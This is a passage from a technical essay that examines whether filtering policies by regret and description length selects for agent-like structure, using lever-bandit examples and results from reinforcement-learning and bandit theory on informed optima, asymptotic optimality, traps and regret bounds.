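If δ goes to 0 while t and n stay fixed, tables can remain. At t = 10, a full lever table has 1,023 rows, which easily fits into 10,000 bits, and its gap is 0. If such a table has a structure score of 0, ϵ is 1 for every δ, including 0. Perfect performance at a fixed horizon therefore proves nothing about structure unless n is too small to hold a table of that depth.

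If t goes to infinity while δ and n stay fixed, every table is eventually excluded. Only finitely many policies fit within the limit, and with deterministic levers a policy's gap never shrinks, since wrong pulls only accumulate. Each policy therefore either gets permanently excluded once its gap exceeds δ, or makes at most 2δ wrong pulls after the first, counting both environments together, however long it runs. *Global Bandits* (2015) similarly observes that in bandits with random payoffs, a learner whose total regret stays finite over time departs from the best arm only finitely many times.

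With δ = 1, the policies that remain forever include the cautious policy that tries both levers and one that follows the switching rule but pulls the wrong lever at step 50 in both environments. A fixed δ therefore allows a policy to make a limited number of mistakes, but not to stop responding to its observations.

Sending δ to 0 and t to infinity together removes these policies as well. For the levers with n fixed, it doesn't matter how quickly each changes, because once δ is below 1/2 and t is large enough, the set contains only policies that never make a wrong pull after the first. Taking the limits one after the other, in either order, leaves the same policies.

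The length limit n has to stay fixed as the horizon t grows. If n grows too, and is always at least 2ᵗ − 1 bits plus the space for the search program, a full table fits at every t and never leaves the set. Altair's limits rule this out because they start with "for every n".

A fixed n guarantees that every policy that eventually does badly drops out, but this may take an extremely long time. For example, a policy could follow the switching rule until step 10¹⁰⁰ and then always pull lever 0. Writing this number takes very few bits, so the policy is only slightly longer than the switching rule. It will eventually fail, but nobody could run it long enough to see that happen.

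Whether δ can be 0 depends on the environments. In the earlier button example, where pressing at step k gives a reward of 1 − 1/k, no single policy is ideal at every horizon. For a fixed n, some step K is the latest at which any policy within the length limit presses. At a horizon t beyond K, the smallest gap is 1/K − 1/t, so the set is empty if δ = 0, but a δ of 1/K always leaves at least one policy. The set can still be empty when we measure regret because the ideal policy's reward keeps rising with the horizon, beyond what any policy within the limit can earn.

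### Random payoffs and limited memory

The same thing can happen with levers if payoffs are random. Suppose the right lever pays with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. A reward from lever 0 or a failure of lever 1 is now evidence for the first environment. The best feasible policy tallies this evidence and pulls whichever lever is ahead. No matter how long it runs, its expected total reward is less than 0.63 below that of someone who knows the right lever from the start.

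The switching rule uses only the latest observation, which indicates the wrong lever with probability 0.1, so the rule chooses the wrong lever that often from the second pull onwards. Each wrong choice loses 0.8 in expectation, which makes the expected loss 0.08 per step for as long as the rule runs. With δ = 1, the switching rule drops out at t = 17.

Adding memory states to a policy slows the loss but doesn't stop it. *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas* (2020) considers finite automata, which are policies with a fixed number of memory states, playing a bandit with random payoffs. One step of its proof covers automata that, from every state, have some chance of pulling a worse arm immediately or on the next step. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is positive. Multiplying it by the difference between the two best arms gives a minimum expected loss for every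 two steps, so average regret per step never falls to 0. For the switching rule, the smallest chance is 0.1 and the difference is 0.8, so the loss is at least 0.04 per step, and the actual loss is 0.08.

If an automaton settles on one lever for good, its expected loss also grows without limit, because with random payoffs it has some chance of settling on the wrong lever. The expected loss of every policy with a fixed number of states therefore eventually exceeds any fixed δ. If n limits the number of states, the set becomes empty at long horizons and the theorem is vacuous again.

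If n limits a program's length but not its working memory, the tally policy can remain, because its instructions are short even though the number it stores may grow. Altair measures length by a policy's shortest specification but doesn't say whether that specification must list every memory state. For a theorem about long horizons, the answer can determine whether any policies remain.

Some policies can also stay within a fixed δ when the exact payoffs are unknown. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, give a randomised policy whose regret stays below a constant at every horizon. It must know the average payoff of the best arm and a positive lower bound on how far the other arms fall short. With the noisy levers, both facts are the same in the two environments, so they can be built into a policy. *Global Bandits* cites the classical result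 that regret grows without limit in the standard bandit problem. That regret is measured against a policy that knows the best arm, a stricter ideal than the best feasible policy.

### Zero regret with almost no structure

With deterministic levers, neither limit removes the rule "repeat a lever that gave a reward, otherwise switch", because its regret is always 0. Its description is also shorter than that of almost any agent. The rule doesn't compare plans or separately represent what it values. If struct gives such a policy a score near 0, ϵ stays near 1 no matter how large t is or how small δ is.

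*What structure is and why it matters* describes an ideal agent to use as a comparison. This agent uses its observations to update its beliefs about all possible worlds, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In the lever example, it has no reason to prefer either lever at first, but after one pull it always pulls the correct one. If it breaks the initial tie in favour of lever 0, it makes the same pulls as the switching rule in both environments.

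Therefore, no measure of performance in these two environments can distinguish the ideal agent from the switching rule. The length limit doesn't help either, because the agent takes longer to describe than the rule, so a tighter limit would exclude the agent first. Altair expects lower values of n to leave more agent-like policies, which is plausible when the alternatives are tables, but here the alternative is a simple rule that suits both environments perfectly.

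Ma and Hermundstad applied a filter of this kind to a slightly harder task. They listed all 268,536 distinct programs with up to five memory states and calculated each one's long-run rate of reward. They called a program good if it did better than "win-stay, lose-go", their name for the switching rule, which is the best program with two states. This amounts to limiting program size and permitting a gap slightly smaller than the switching rule's.

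Of all these programs, 4,230 (1.6%) were good. Ma and Hermundstad then checked how many of the good programs one could derive by dividing the ideal strategy's range of beliefs into a few discrete levels, and found only 58 (1.4%). This share fell exponentially as they allowed larger programs. They also found that a single small change to a good program tended to produce another good program, so selecting by performance left a large connected family of varied designs.

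These numbers don't measure agent structure. A program may keep track of the better port without matching a simplified version of the ideal belief, and none of the programs needs to plan. The performance requirement was also fairly lenient, and a smaller δ might leave a larger share of belief-like programs. But the result is still a reason not to expect good performance on one simple task to favour the structure a theorist would design. When the better port changes very often, even the ideal strategy does little better than the switching rule.

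A more varied environment class can exclude the switching rule. Suppose we add a third, equally likely environment in which lever 0 pays on odd steps and lever 1 on even steps. (The shared environment state then has to include the time.) In this environment, the switching rule gets a reward on its first pull, stays with lever 0 and gets nothing on its second. It then switches after every failure but always picks the lever that doesn't pay, so its total stays at 1. Its performance across the three environments is 2t/3, while the best feasible policy reaches t − 2/3. The gap is (t − 2)/3, so with δ = 1 the switching rule is excluded at t = 6.

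The policies that replace it have to distinguish three environments and, in the third, keep track of whether the step is odd or even. Five memory states are enough: one for the first pull, one for each of the two constant environments, and two for the alternating one. With the extra environment, the policy has to remember more about the world it is in, but it still doesn't have to plan. As long as the class contains only a few simple environments, a short policy can have the right response to each built in.

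Regret can keep the set from being empty, but any pressure towards agent structure has to come from the environments.

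## Which policy counts as ideal

Altair measures the gap from "ideal" performance without saying whose performance that is. So far, Best(t) has been the highest performance that any policy can reach without being told its environment. The ideal could also be the performance of a policy that is told its environment, the best performance within the length limit, or the performance of some particular agent. If no policy can come close to the chosen ideal, the filtered set is empty, just as it is with a high absolute threshold.

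### The informed optimum

An informed policy receives the identity of its environment before the first step, so it can choose the best actions from the start. The informed optimum is the best performance achievable in each environment separately, averaged over the environments with the usual weights. With two levers, an informed policy never pulls the wrong lever, so the informed optimum is t.

The best feasible policy isn't told which environment it is in, and it reaches only t − 1/2. So if δ is below 1/2, no policy qualifies at any time, whatever the length limit.

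Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), calls the informed policy "infeasible" and proves that no feasible policy performs better. This follows because the best feasible policy's performance is a weighted average of its performance in each environment, and it cannot do better in any environment than the best policy for that environment.

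A policy's gap from the informed optimum therefore has two parts:

Informed(t) − perf(π,t) = [Informed(t) − Best(t)] + [Best(t) − perf(π,t)].

The first bracket is the loss from starting out ignorant, which is the same for every policy. Changing the ideal therefore uses up part of the permitted gap but never changes how policies rank at a given horizon. The loss is 1/2 with two equally likely levers, 0.1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and below 0.63 at every horizon in the noisy version. A slightly larger δ makes up for this loss in all these cases.

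### A choice that a policy cannot undo

In other environments, the loss from ignorance grows forever. Suppose that the first action opens one of two doors, and the policy then stays in the room behind it. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, including the first, and the other always gives 0. Two environments are equally likely, and they differ only in which room is behind which door. Whichever door a policy opens, its total reward after t steps is t in one environment and 0 in the other, so every policy has a performance of t/2. The informed optimum is t, so every policy falls short of it by t/2 on average, and no later action can reduce this loss. With δ = 1, the set is empty from the third step onwards.

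Every policy has a gap of 0 relative to the best feasible policy and stays in the set. This is fair because no policy is better than any other in these two environments.

The difference between the two standards is more useful when skill still matters after a door is opened. Suppose that opening a door pays nothing, the good room contains the two levers, and the bad room never pays. This gives four equally likely environments, one for each combination of good door and right lever. An informed policy collects t − 1. The best feasible policy gets into the good room half the time and then loses half a pull on average while finding the right lever, so it collects (t − 3/2)/2. This is t/2 − 1/4 less than the informed optimum, so with δ = 1 the set is again empty from the third step.

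A policy that always pulls the same lever reaches a performance of (t − 1)/4, which is (t − 2)/4 less than the best feasible performance. If the best feasible policy is the ideal and δ = 1, the filter excludes this policy at t = 7 and keeps policies that find the right lever. The filter therefore still selects for learning, even though every policy enters the bad room half the time.

### Approaching the informed optimum

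A policy may still approach the informed optimum in the long run if early mistakes can stop mattering. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward per step converges to the informed policy's average in every environment of the class. The switching rule is self-optimising in the two-lever example, because one wrong pull lowers its average over t steps by at most 1/t, but no policy is self-optimising in the two-door example.

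Hutter proves that if a class allows any self-optimising policies, the best feasible policy for that class is self-optimising too. In the proof, the best feasible policy's loss in any one environment is at most another policy's average loss across the class divided by that environment's weight. For the levers, the switching rule has an average loss of 1/2 and each environment has a weight of 1/2, so the bound is 1. The switching rule is itself a best feasible policy, and it reaches this bound with a loss of 1 in the second environment.

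Self-optimising policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often. The policy he constructs acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best plan for that estimate. His result for total reward allows a different policy at each horizon, which he describes as a weakness. He removes this weakness by discounting, giving later rewards less weight so that an endless sum stays finite.

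In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider a much larger class, containing every deterministic environment that a program can compute. At each step they compare the discounted reward a policy collects from then on with the most that any policy could collect from the same situation. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this difference shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average difference over all steps so far shrinks to zero in every environment.

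They prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the discount function is computable. Suppose there are two levers, where lever 0 always pays 1/2 and lever 1 pays nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of pulls on lever 1. A second environment is identical up to that time, but afterwards a long enough run of pulls on lever 1 makes it pay 1 at every pull. The policy never makes a run that long, so it continues to earn 1/2 when it could earn more.

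Weak optimality is also hard to achieve. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the policy does not take, so no computable policy is weakly optimal. An incomputable weakly optimal policy exists under geometric discounting, where each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous step's. It plans with the first listed environment that fits its observations so far, and occasionally explores at random in increasingly long bursts. If step k instead has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), which leaves more weight on the distant future, no policy is weakly optimal.

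Opposing environments can also eventually leave Altair's filter with an empty set. Suppose that policies are deterministic programs of at most n bits, and that every environment in this large class has some positive weight. Each policy then has an opposing environment, with some weight w, in which it earns nothing and an informed policy earns t, so its average gap from the informed optimum is at least wt. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of these weights is the smallest, and the set is empty once t exceeds δ divided by that weight. This could take an extremely long time. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the opposing environment is roughly as complex as the policy itself, so a weighting that favours simplicity might give the environment opposing a 10,000-bit policy a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

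### Why the best feasible policy may not explore

AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by Hutter, that maximises expected discounted reward over all computable environments. Its prior, the set of weights it starts with, favours simpler environments. AIXI is therefore a best feasible policy for that class and prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. The key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

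In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) observe that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments. They propose agents that act on optimistic assumptions about the environment and succeed in any finite class.

Stopping exploration is sometimes sensible, though. Suppose lever 0 always pays 1/2. In one environment, which has probability 0.1, lever 1 pays 1 at every pull. In the other, which has probability 0.9, the first pull of lever 1 pays nothing and ends all payments forever. The best feasible policy never pulls lever 1 and earns t/2. Pulling lever 1 from the start earns 0.1t on average, which is 0.4t less.

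An asymptotically optimal policy nevertheless has to pull lever 1 at some point, because otherwise it would earn 1/2 forever in the environment where it could earn 1. If pulling the lever ends the payments, the policy still counts as optimal, because every action is equally good from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their own definitions have this problem, and think it may be unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. The gap of an asymptotically optimal policy eventually exceeds any fixed δ, whereas the best feasible policy has a gap of 0 at every horizon but is not asymptotically optimal.

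*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) states a condition, called recoverability, that rules out such traps. It compares a policy that behaves well all along with one that behaves as badly as possible up to time t and then switches to the best policy for its environment. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected reward after time t shrinks to zero as t grows. The levers in the original example are recoverable because a policy can change levers at any time, but the doors are not.

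Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, and under some assumptions about discounting, a policy that is asymptotically optimal on average has total regret that grows more slowly than time. They measure this regret against the informed optimum and without discounting, as in Altair's set-up. One such policy is Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again.

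Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, and Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomised policy is. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) is about such an agent, as its title indicates. Strong asymptotic optimality would not prevent a policy from falling into traps.

### An agent that is still learning

Altair assumes that the most agent-like policy is ideal in the long run. The cautious policy is ideal in the long run and has a fixed gap of 1/2, but the gap of such a policy can also keep growing. Leike and colleagues describe a policy that pulls the wrong arm of a bandit at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Similarly, a policy in the lever example could find the right lever but still pull the wrong one at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on in both environments. Its average loss per step would approach zero, but its gap would reach 2 at the fourth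 step and 9 after 1,000 steps.

Even a sensible agent that avoids these mistakes can have a large gap because it is still learning. Leike and colleagues describe a family of bandits that shows this. With numbers chosen for illustration, there are 101 arms and 100 equally likely environments. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.999. One of the other arms, a different one in each environment, always gives a reward of 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. A policy that always pulls arm 1 gets only 0.001 less per step than the informed optimum, but it never learns anything. A policy that tries the other arms in turn until one gives a reward makes 49.5 unrewarded pulls on average, then loses nothing.

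The policy that never learns is the best feasible one until about t = 49,500. With δ = 1, the filter keeps this policy until t = 50,500, but it discards the exploring policy, which does learn, from the second step until t = 48,500.

No single policy here stays within δ = 1 at every horizon. To finish within 1 of the exploring policy in the long run, a policy would have to do much of its exploring in the first 2,000 steps, when the filter permits a total loss of at most 3. This happens because Best(t) is the performance of a policy designed for horizon t, while the policies in Altair's filter aren't given the horizon.

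An agent can also fall short because it considers more possibilities than the class contains. Suppose an agent also considers a third environment, in which the paying lever alternates. If lever 0 pays at first, the agent may pull lever 1 to find out whether the payoffs alternate. This is an ideal choice when all three environments are equally likely. If the class contains only the original two, the agent wastes a pull in the first environment, so it reaches t − 1 and any δ below 1/2 excludes it. The switching rule, which can't represent the third environment, has a gap of 0.

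So at a finite horizon, a strict filter can favour policies with the right response built in over policies that have to work it out. Altair's presumption might be true of an agent's average performance over an endless run without guaranteeing that the agent is in the set at any testable horizon.

### Reference policies and reference classes

It can also be hard to find out what the best policy achieves. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, argue that in a complex environment, assessing an optimal policy can take an intractably long time, or even forever. They therefore measure regret against a reference policy, or against a class of them. If the reference policy earns λ per step in the long run, an agent's regret after t steps is λt minus the agent's expected total reward. For a class, the regret is the largest regret relative to any member.

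A policy's averaging time measures how long the policy takes to assess. It is the smallest number τ for which the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is always within τ/T of λ, whatever has happened before. Always pulling lever 0 has an averaging time of 0, since every pull gives the same reward. Alternating between the levers has an averaging time of 1/2, because the total over an odd number of steps T is half a reward above or below λT.

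Dong and colleagues analyse an agent that uses a form of Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each situation the agent can distinguish. As the agent gains experience, it performs competitively with reference policies that take longer and longer to assess, and the time it needs to do so does not depend on how complex the environment is. The agent may never fully match their performance, because it works with a simplified summary of its history. Its eventual loss per step is at most a constant multiple of the error the summary introduces.

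This approach doesn't help with traps, because the averaging time has to hold after every history. A policy that opens the good door earns 1 per step, but after a history in which it opened the bad door, it would earn nothing however long it ran. So every policy's averaging time is infinite in the two-door example.

Given Altair's length limit, the policies of at most n bits are a natural reference class. One version of the ideal is the highest performance that any single policy in this class achieves across all the environments. Some policy in the class always attains it, so the filtered set is never empty. But the standard falls when n does. If n is too small to allow memory, the two constant lever policies have a regret of 0 and stay in the set forever, although they learn nothing.

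Dong and colleagues compute regret within each environment, so their definition gives a different ideal for the same class. Even if the class contains only the two constant policies, always pulling lever 0 earns t in the first environment and always pulling lever 1 earns t in the second, so the ideal is t in both, the same as the informed optimum. Restricting the class to simple policies therefore doesn't make the ideal attainable if a different policy can be chosen for each environment. To keep it attainable, one has to average over the environments first and then choose the best policy.

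### When the environment reacts

All these standards assume that the rival policy has its own run in the environment. If the environment reacts to what a policy does, we cannot evaluate the rival by holding fixed the observations from another policy's run and asking how well other actions would have done.

Dong and colleagues simulate a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step. Slow service is free but finishes in any given step only half the time. The number of arrivals depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. Always using fast service earns $0.50 per step, the most any policy can earn. But arrivals recorded under slow service reflect the station's poor reputation, and if one holds them fixed, fast service looks like an expense with little benefit.

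Dong and colleagues compare their Q-learning agent with two simpler agents that never abandon slow service. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it will not change. The other also tries fast service on a small fraction of steps, which hardly affects the longest of a dozen service times. The Q-learning agent eventually earns more by changing its service, because its estimates account for how service affects later arrivals.

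Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why the usual definition of regret has this flaw. Let x₁, x₂, … be the actions that a policy took, y₁, y₂, … a rival sequence, and rₖ the reward at step k, which may depend on all actions up to then. In terms of rewards, standard regret is the largest value, over the rival sequences, of

Σₖ [rₖ(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ) − rₖ(x₁, …, xₖ)].

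The rival's action at each step follows the policy's own earlier actions, so the environment never reacts to the rival. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, in which the rival plays its whole sequence from the start:

Σₖ [rₖ(y₁, …, yₖ) − rₖ(x₁, …, xₖ)].

Suppose a policy has opened the bad door. Its standard regret is 1 however long it runs, because changing any later action alone would have gained nothing, while its policy regret is t. Arora and colleagues use a nearly identical trap, in which the policy's standard regret is 0, to prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee a policy regret that grows more slowly than time against every reactive environment. They also point out that an algorithm can keep its standard regret small without learning anything useful, by repeatedly choosing an action that makes every option do badly on the next step. Its standard regret stays small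 because the alternatives it is compared with also do badly.

If rewards depend only on the current action, as with the two levers, the definitions agree. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) accepts standard regret as meaningful in such cases but finds no natural interpretation for it when the opponent adapts. In an intermediate case, the environment reacts only to the last m actions. Arora and colleagues have the algorithm repeat each action for a block of more than m steps, so that the later rewards in the block depend on that action alone. Policy regret can then grow more slowly than time. They compare the memory limit to the assumption that an environment allows rapid recovery from mistakes.

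Altair's filter evaluates every policy on its own run from the start in every environment, so Best(t) − perf(π,t) already accounts for such reactions. The comparators must also be policies, unlike the fixed sequences of actions used by Arora and colleagues, which can't change in response to observations.

### A named agent, and whether that is circular

The remaining option is to choose a policy that everyone accepts as an agent and use its performance as the ideal. If the agent is short enough, the filtered set always contains at least the agent itself. How much the filter excludes depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that the named agent is the cautious policy that tries both levers first. It reaches t − 1, so the switching rule has a regret of −1/2. For ten steps and δ = 0, the four ideals compare as follows:

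| Ideal | Value at t = 10 | Can a policy attain it? | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed optimum | 10 | No | Nothing |
| Best feasible policy | 9.5 | Yes, but n may exclude it | The switching rule's behaviour and its mirror image |
| Best policy within n, if n rules out memory | 5 | Yes, always | The two constant policies |
| Named agent (the cautious policy) | 9 | Yes, if the agent fits within n | 38 behaviours with at most one wrong pull after the first |

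The theorem that nearly ideal policies are agents can be false even if ideal performance is defined as what an agent achieves, so the definition does not make the theorem circular. The filter uses only the agent's score, not its structure, and another policy can reach the same score by different means. With two levers, for example, the switching rule makes the same pulls as the ideal agent. If struct gives this rule a low score, the theorem is false in that case.

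The theorem becomes circular if struct itself measures performance, and it loses its content if one may choose the agent after seeing the policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any policy and any finite lifetime, some prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones for AIXI, so at a fixed horizon any policy is ideal for some version of AIXI. This prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but it gives a great deal to one that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A Bayesian agent with this prior follows the policy because it expects to lose too much reward by deviating.

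A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion needs no prior, but it cannot single out an ideal policy in the class of all computable environments, where Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any rival policy, some environment rewards the original policy's action and punishes the rival's at the first point where the two differ. The criterion does exclude some policies when there are only the two lever environments, since the switching rule does as well as always pulling lever 0 in the first and, from the second step onwards, better in the other.

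So the weights have to be fixed before anyone looks at the policies. The best feasible policy then depends only on the environments, their weights and the performance measure, so one can define it without saying what an agent is. This avoids the charge of circularity, but the weights still determine which behaviour counts as ideal. In the example where lever 1 may end all payments, the ideal policy never touches it if the probability of the favourable environment is below 1/2, and pulls it at once if the probability is above 1/2. Altair suggests using probabilities that an agent could reasonably anticipate, which would exclude incomputable ones. But probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are computable, and with them the ideal policy never explores.

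## How the permitted gap should depend on time

A permitted gap of 1 works for two levers with fixed payoffs because a good policy soon stops losing reward. With random payoffs, even a good policy's total loss may grow without limit. The permitted gap then has to grow with time too, or the filter has to replace total regret with another measure, such as regret per step or discounted regret.

### A fixed limit when payoffs are random

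Suppose the better lever pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. As with the earlier noisy levers, total regret can stay bounded if we know the two rates but not which lever has which. Bubeck and colleagues describe a simple policy that first tries each lever once. It then pulls the lever with the higher average payoff so far if that average is above 0.55, halfway between the two rates. Otherwise it pulls both levers once more. If Δ is the difference between the rates, the policy's regret against the informed optimum never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ. That bound is about 160 here, which is loose, but it holds at every horizon.

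The guarantee disappears if the best rate is unknown too. Suppose lever 0 pays with probability 0.5 in both environments, while lever 1 pays with probability 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Pulling lever 0 now says nothing about which environment the policy is in, and finding out by pulling lever 1 costs 0.1 per pull in the first. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, prove that for pairs like this, no policy can keep its regret from growing at least logarithmically in both environments. With these numbers, their argument runs as follows:

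1. Let R be the policy's regret in the first environment by time t. The policy pulls lever 1 there 10R times on average, so with probability at least 1/2 it does so no more than 20R times.
2. Each possible payoff of lever 1 is at least 2/3 as likely in the second environment as in the first. So in the second environment, the policy pulls lever 1 no more than 20R times with probability at least ½ × (2/3)²⁰ᴿ.
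3. Every pull of lever 0 costs 0.1 in the second environment, so the regret there is at least 0.05 × (t − 20R) × (2/3)²⁰ᴿ.

If R stays at 1, the last expression is about 0.000015 × (t − 20), which is tiny but grows in proportion to t. It stops growing only if R grows at least in proportion to ln t. So for any fixed δ, the average regret of every policy eventually exceeds δ, and the filtered set is empty. The argument treats each horizon separately, so it also covers policies designed for a single horizon. Measuring regret against the best feasible policy would subtract this unavoidable loss, but it would require working out what that policy achieves.

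Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a sharper bound in 1985. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, state it for levers that pay either 0 or 1. It covers only policies that learn in every such environment. More exactly, whatever the levers' rates, the expected number of pulls of a worse lever must grow more slowly than every positive power of t. Without this condition the bound would be false, since a policy that always pulls lever 1 has no regret wherever lever 1 is better. For two levers with rates p < q, the regret of any policy that meets the condition is, in the long run, at least

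(q − p) ln t / kl(p,q), where kl(p,q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl(p,q) measures the average evidence each pull of the worse lever gives that its rate is p and not q. For rates of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.0204, which makes the bound about 4.9 ln t. At t = 10,000 that is roughly 45, or about 450 pulls of the worse lever. These figures are only indicative, because the bound describes the limit of long runs. Until about t = 275, the formula gives more than 0.1t, the most any policy can lose.

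The formula also fails at moderate horizons when the levers are very similar. For rates of 0.5 and 0.51 it gives about 50 ln t, which is 460 at t = 10,000, although no policy can lose more than 100 by then. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) therefore also gives a bound for the worst environment at a given horizon. With K levers, this worst-case regret is at least of order √(Kt). In the hardest environments, the rates differ by about 1/√t. This difference is too small to detect reliably within t steps, but losing 1/√t at each of t steps adds up to √t.

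The two bounds are consistent because the worst environment changes with the horizon, while in any one environment a good policy's regret eventually grows only like ln t. When performance is averaged over a few environments with fixed weights, a permitted gap of c ln t is sufficient if c is large enough for the hardest of them. A gap that has to hold in every possible environment of this kind must grow like √t.

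### Regret per step

Both ln t and √t grow more slowly than t, so regret per step can still shrink to 0. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.6, a policy that matches the lower bound loses about 0.0045 per step over 10,000 steps and 0.00007 over a million. A limit on regret per step therefore still permits good learning policies at long horizons, even when regret is measured against the informed optimum. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) notes that an early procedure by Robbins made regret per step shrink to 0, but that nobody knew how to make regret grow as slowly as possible until Lai and Robbins's 1985 paper.

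This weaker requirement also allows policies that never stop making mistakes. With deterministic levers, a fixed limit of 0.01 per step always allows a policy that pulls the wrong lever at every hundredth step. A limit that shrinks to 0 excludes that policy, but may still allow one whose mistakes become rarer and rarer, like the earlier policy that pulls the wrong lever at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) gives a similar example. Mistakes can also be much more frequent. A policy that finds the paying lever and then pulls the other one at steps 4, 9, 16 and every later square number has made 99 such mistakes in each environment by t = 10,000, but its regret per step is 0.0099 and keeps shrinking towards 0.

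Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that an algorithm with small regret may still behave as badly as possible infinitely often, and that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many slight ones. They point out that in medicine, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

Dann and colleagues also show that with random payoffs, a policy sometimes has to keep pulling the worse lever. Suppose lever 0 pays with probability 0.6 and lever 1 with probability 0.5, and a policy has some chance of never pulling lever 1 again after finitely many pulls. The payoffs that made it stop could also occur in an environment where lever 1 pays with probability 0.7, and the policy would then lose an average of 0.1 per step forever. So a policy must pull each lever infinitely often for its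 regret per step to vanish in every such environment. Endless mistakes can therefore be necessary for learning or, as with the square-numbered steps, pointless, and a limit on regret restricts only how much payoff is lost to them.

As an alternative, Dann and colleagues propose a guarantee called Uniform-PAC (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") for a learner that attempts a task repeatedly, in episodes. With high probability, the number of episodes in which the learner loses more than ε must be at most some polynomial in 1/ε, for every ε at once. A learner with this guarantee converges to the best behaviour with high probability. The policy that errs at square-numbered steps cannot satisfy the guarantee, because it makes infinitely many mistakes of the same size.

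Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both vanishing expected regret per step and a finite limit on its number of sizeable mistakes in all environments with two random levers. An algorithm with the Uniform-PAC guarantee must have a small chance of failing permanently. This lowers its measured performance when performance is an expected value, as in Altair's most natural version. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a Uniform-PAC algorithm could still do something very bad at an extremely late step.

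A vanishing average also admits policies that explore very little. Salomon and colleagues study a family of policies that pull the lever with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(ρ ln t / s),

where s is the number of times the policy has pulled that lever. The second term is a bonus for levers that the policy has rarely tried, and ρ sets its size. If ρ is below 1/2, regret grows only like ln t when payoffs are fixed, but roughly like t^(1 − 2ρ) in some environments with random payoffs. With ρ = 0.1, that is t^0.8. Regret per step still goes to 0, but it takes 32 times as many steps to fall by half. Any fixed limit per step eventually admits this policy, although in some environments it takes extremely long to learn.

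### Discounted regret

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a policy's discounted performance over an endless run is

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where rₖ is the reward at step k. The factor 1 − γ scales the sum so that a policy that gets 1 at every step scores 1. Since performance is bounded, one can state the permitted gap as a fraction of ideal performance that doesn't change with the horizon.

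If γ also stays fixed, though, longer runs soon stop making any difference. In the deterministic two-lever example, the look-up table that is correct for the first m steps and then always pulls lever 0 has an average loss of γᵐ/2, while the best feasible policy scores (1 + γ)/2. For γ = 0.99, the table's normalised regret is therefore 0.99ᵐ/1.99, which falls below 0.01 at m = 390. A table that is correct for 390 steps passes at every horizon, because all later steps together are worth less than 2% of the total. A length limit of 10,000 bits doesn't exclude this table, since the most compact kind can cover 5,000 steps within that limit.

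The required length grows as γ approaches 1. It is 3,911 steps for γ = 0.999 and 39,119 for γ = 0.9999, so at the latter value even the most compact table no longer fits. The following comparison uses a permitted gap of 1 for total regret and 0.01 for the other measures:

| Policy | Total regret | Regret per step | Discounted regret, γ = 0.99 | Discounted regret, γ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
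| Always pulls lever 0 | Out from t = 4 | Out from t = 2 | Out from t = 2 | Out |
| Table correct for 390 steps | Out from t = 393 | Out from t = 398 | Always in | Out once γ is slightly above 0.99 |
| Errs at steps 4, 9, 16, … | Out from t = 9 | Always in from t = 9,700 | Out from t = 4 | In by γ = 0.9999 |

As γ approaches 1, discounted regret behaves like regret per step over an ever longer run. It rules out every fixed table but allows policies that make mistakes less and less often.

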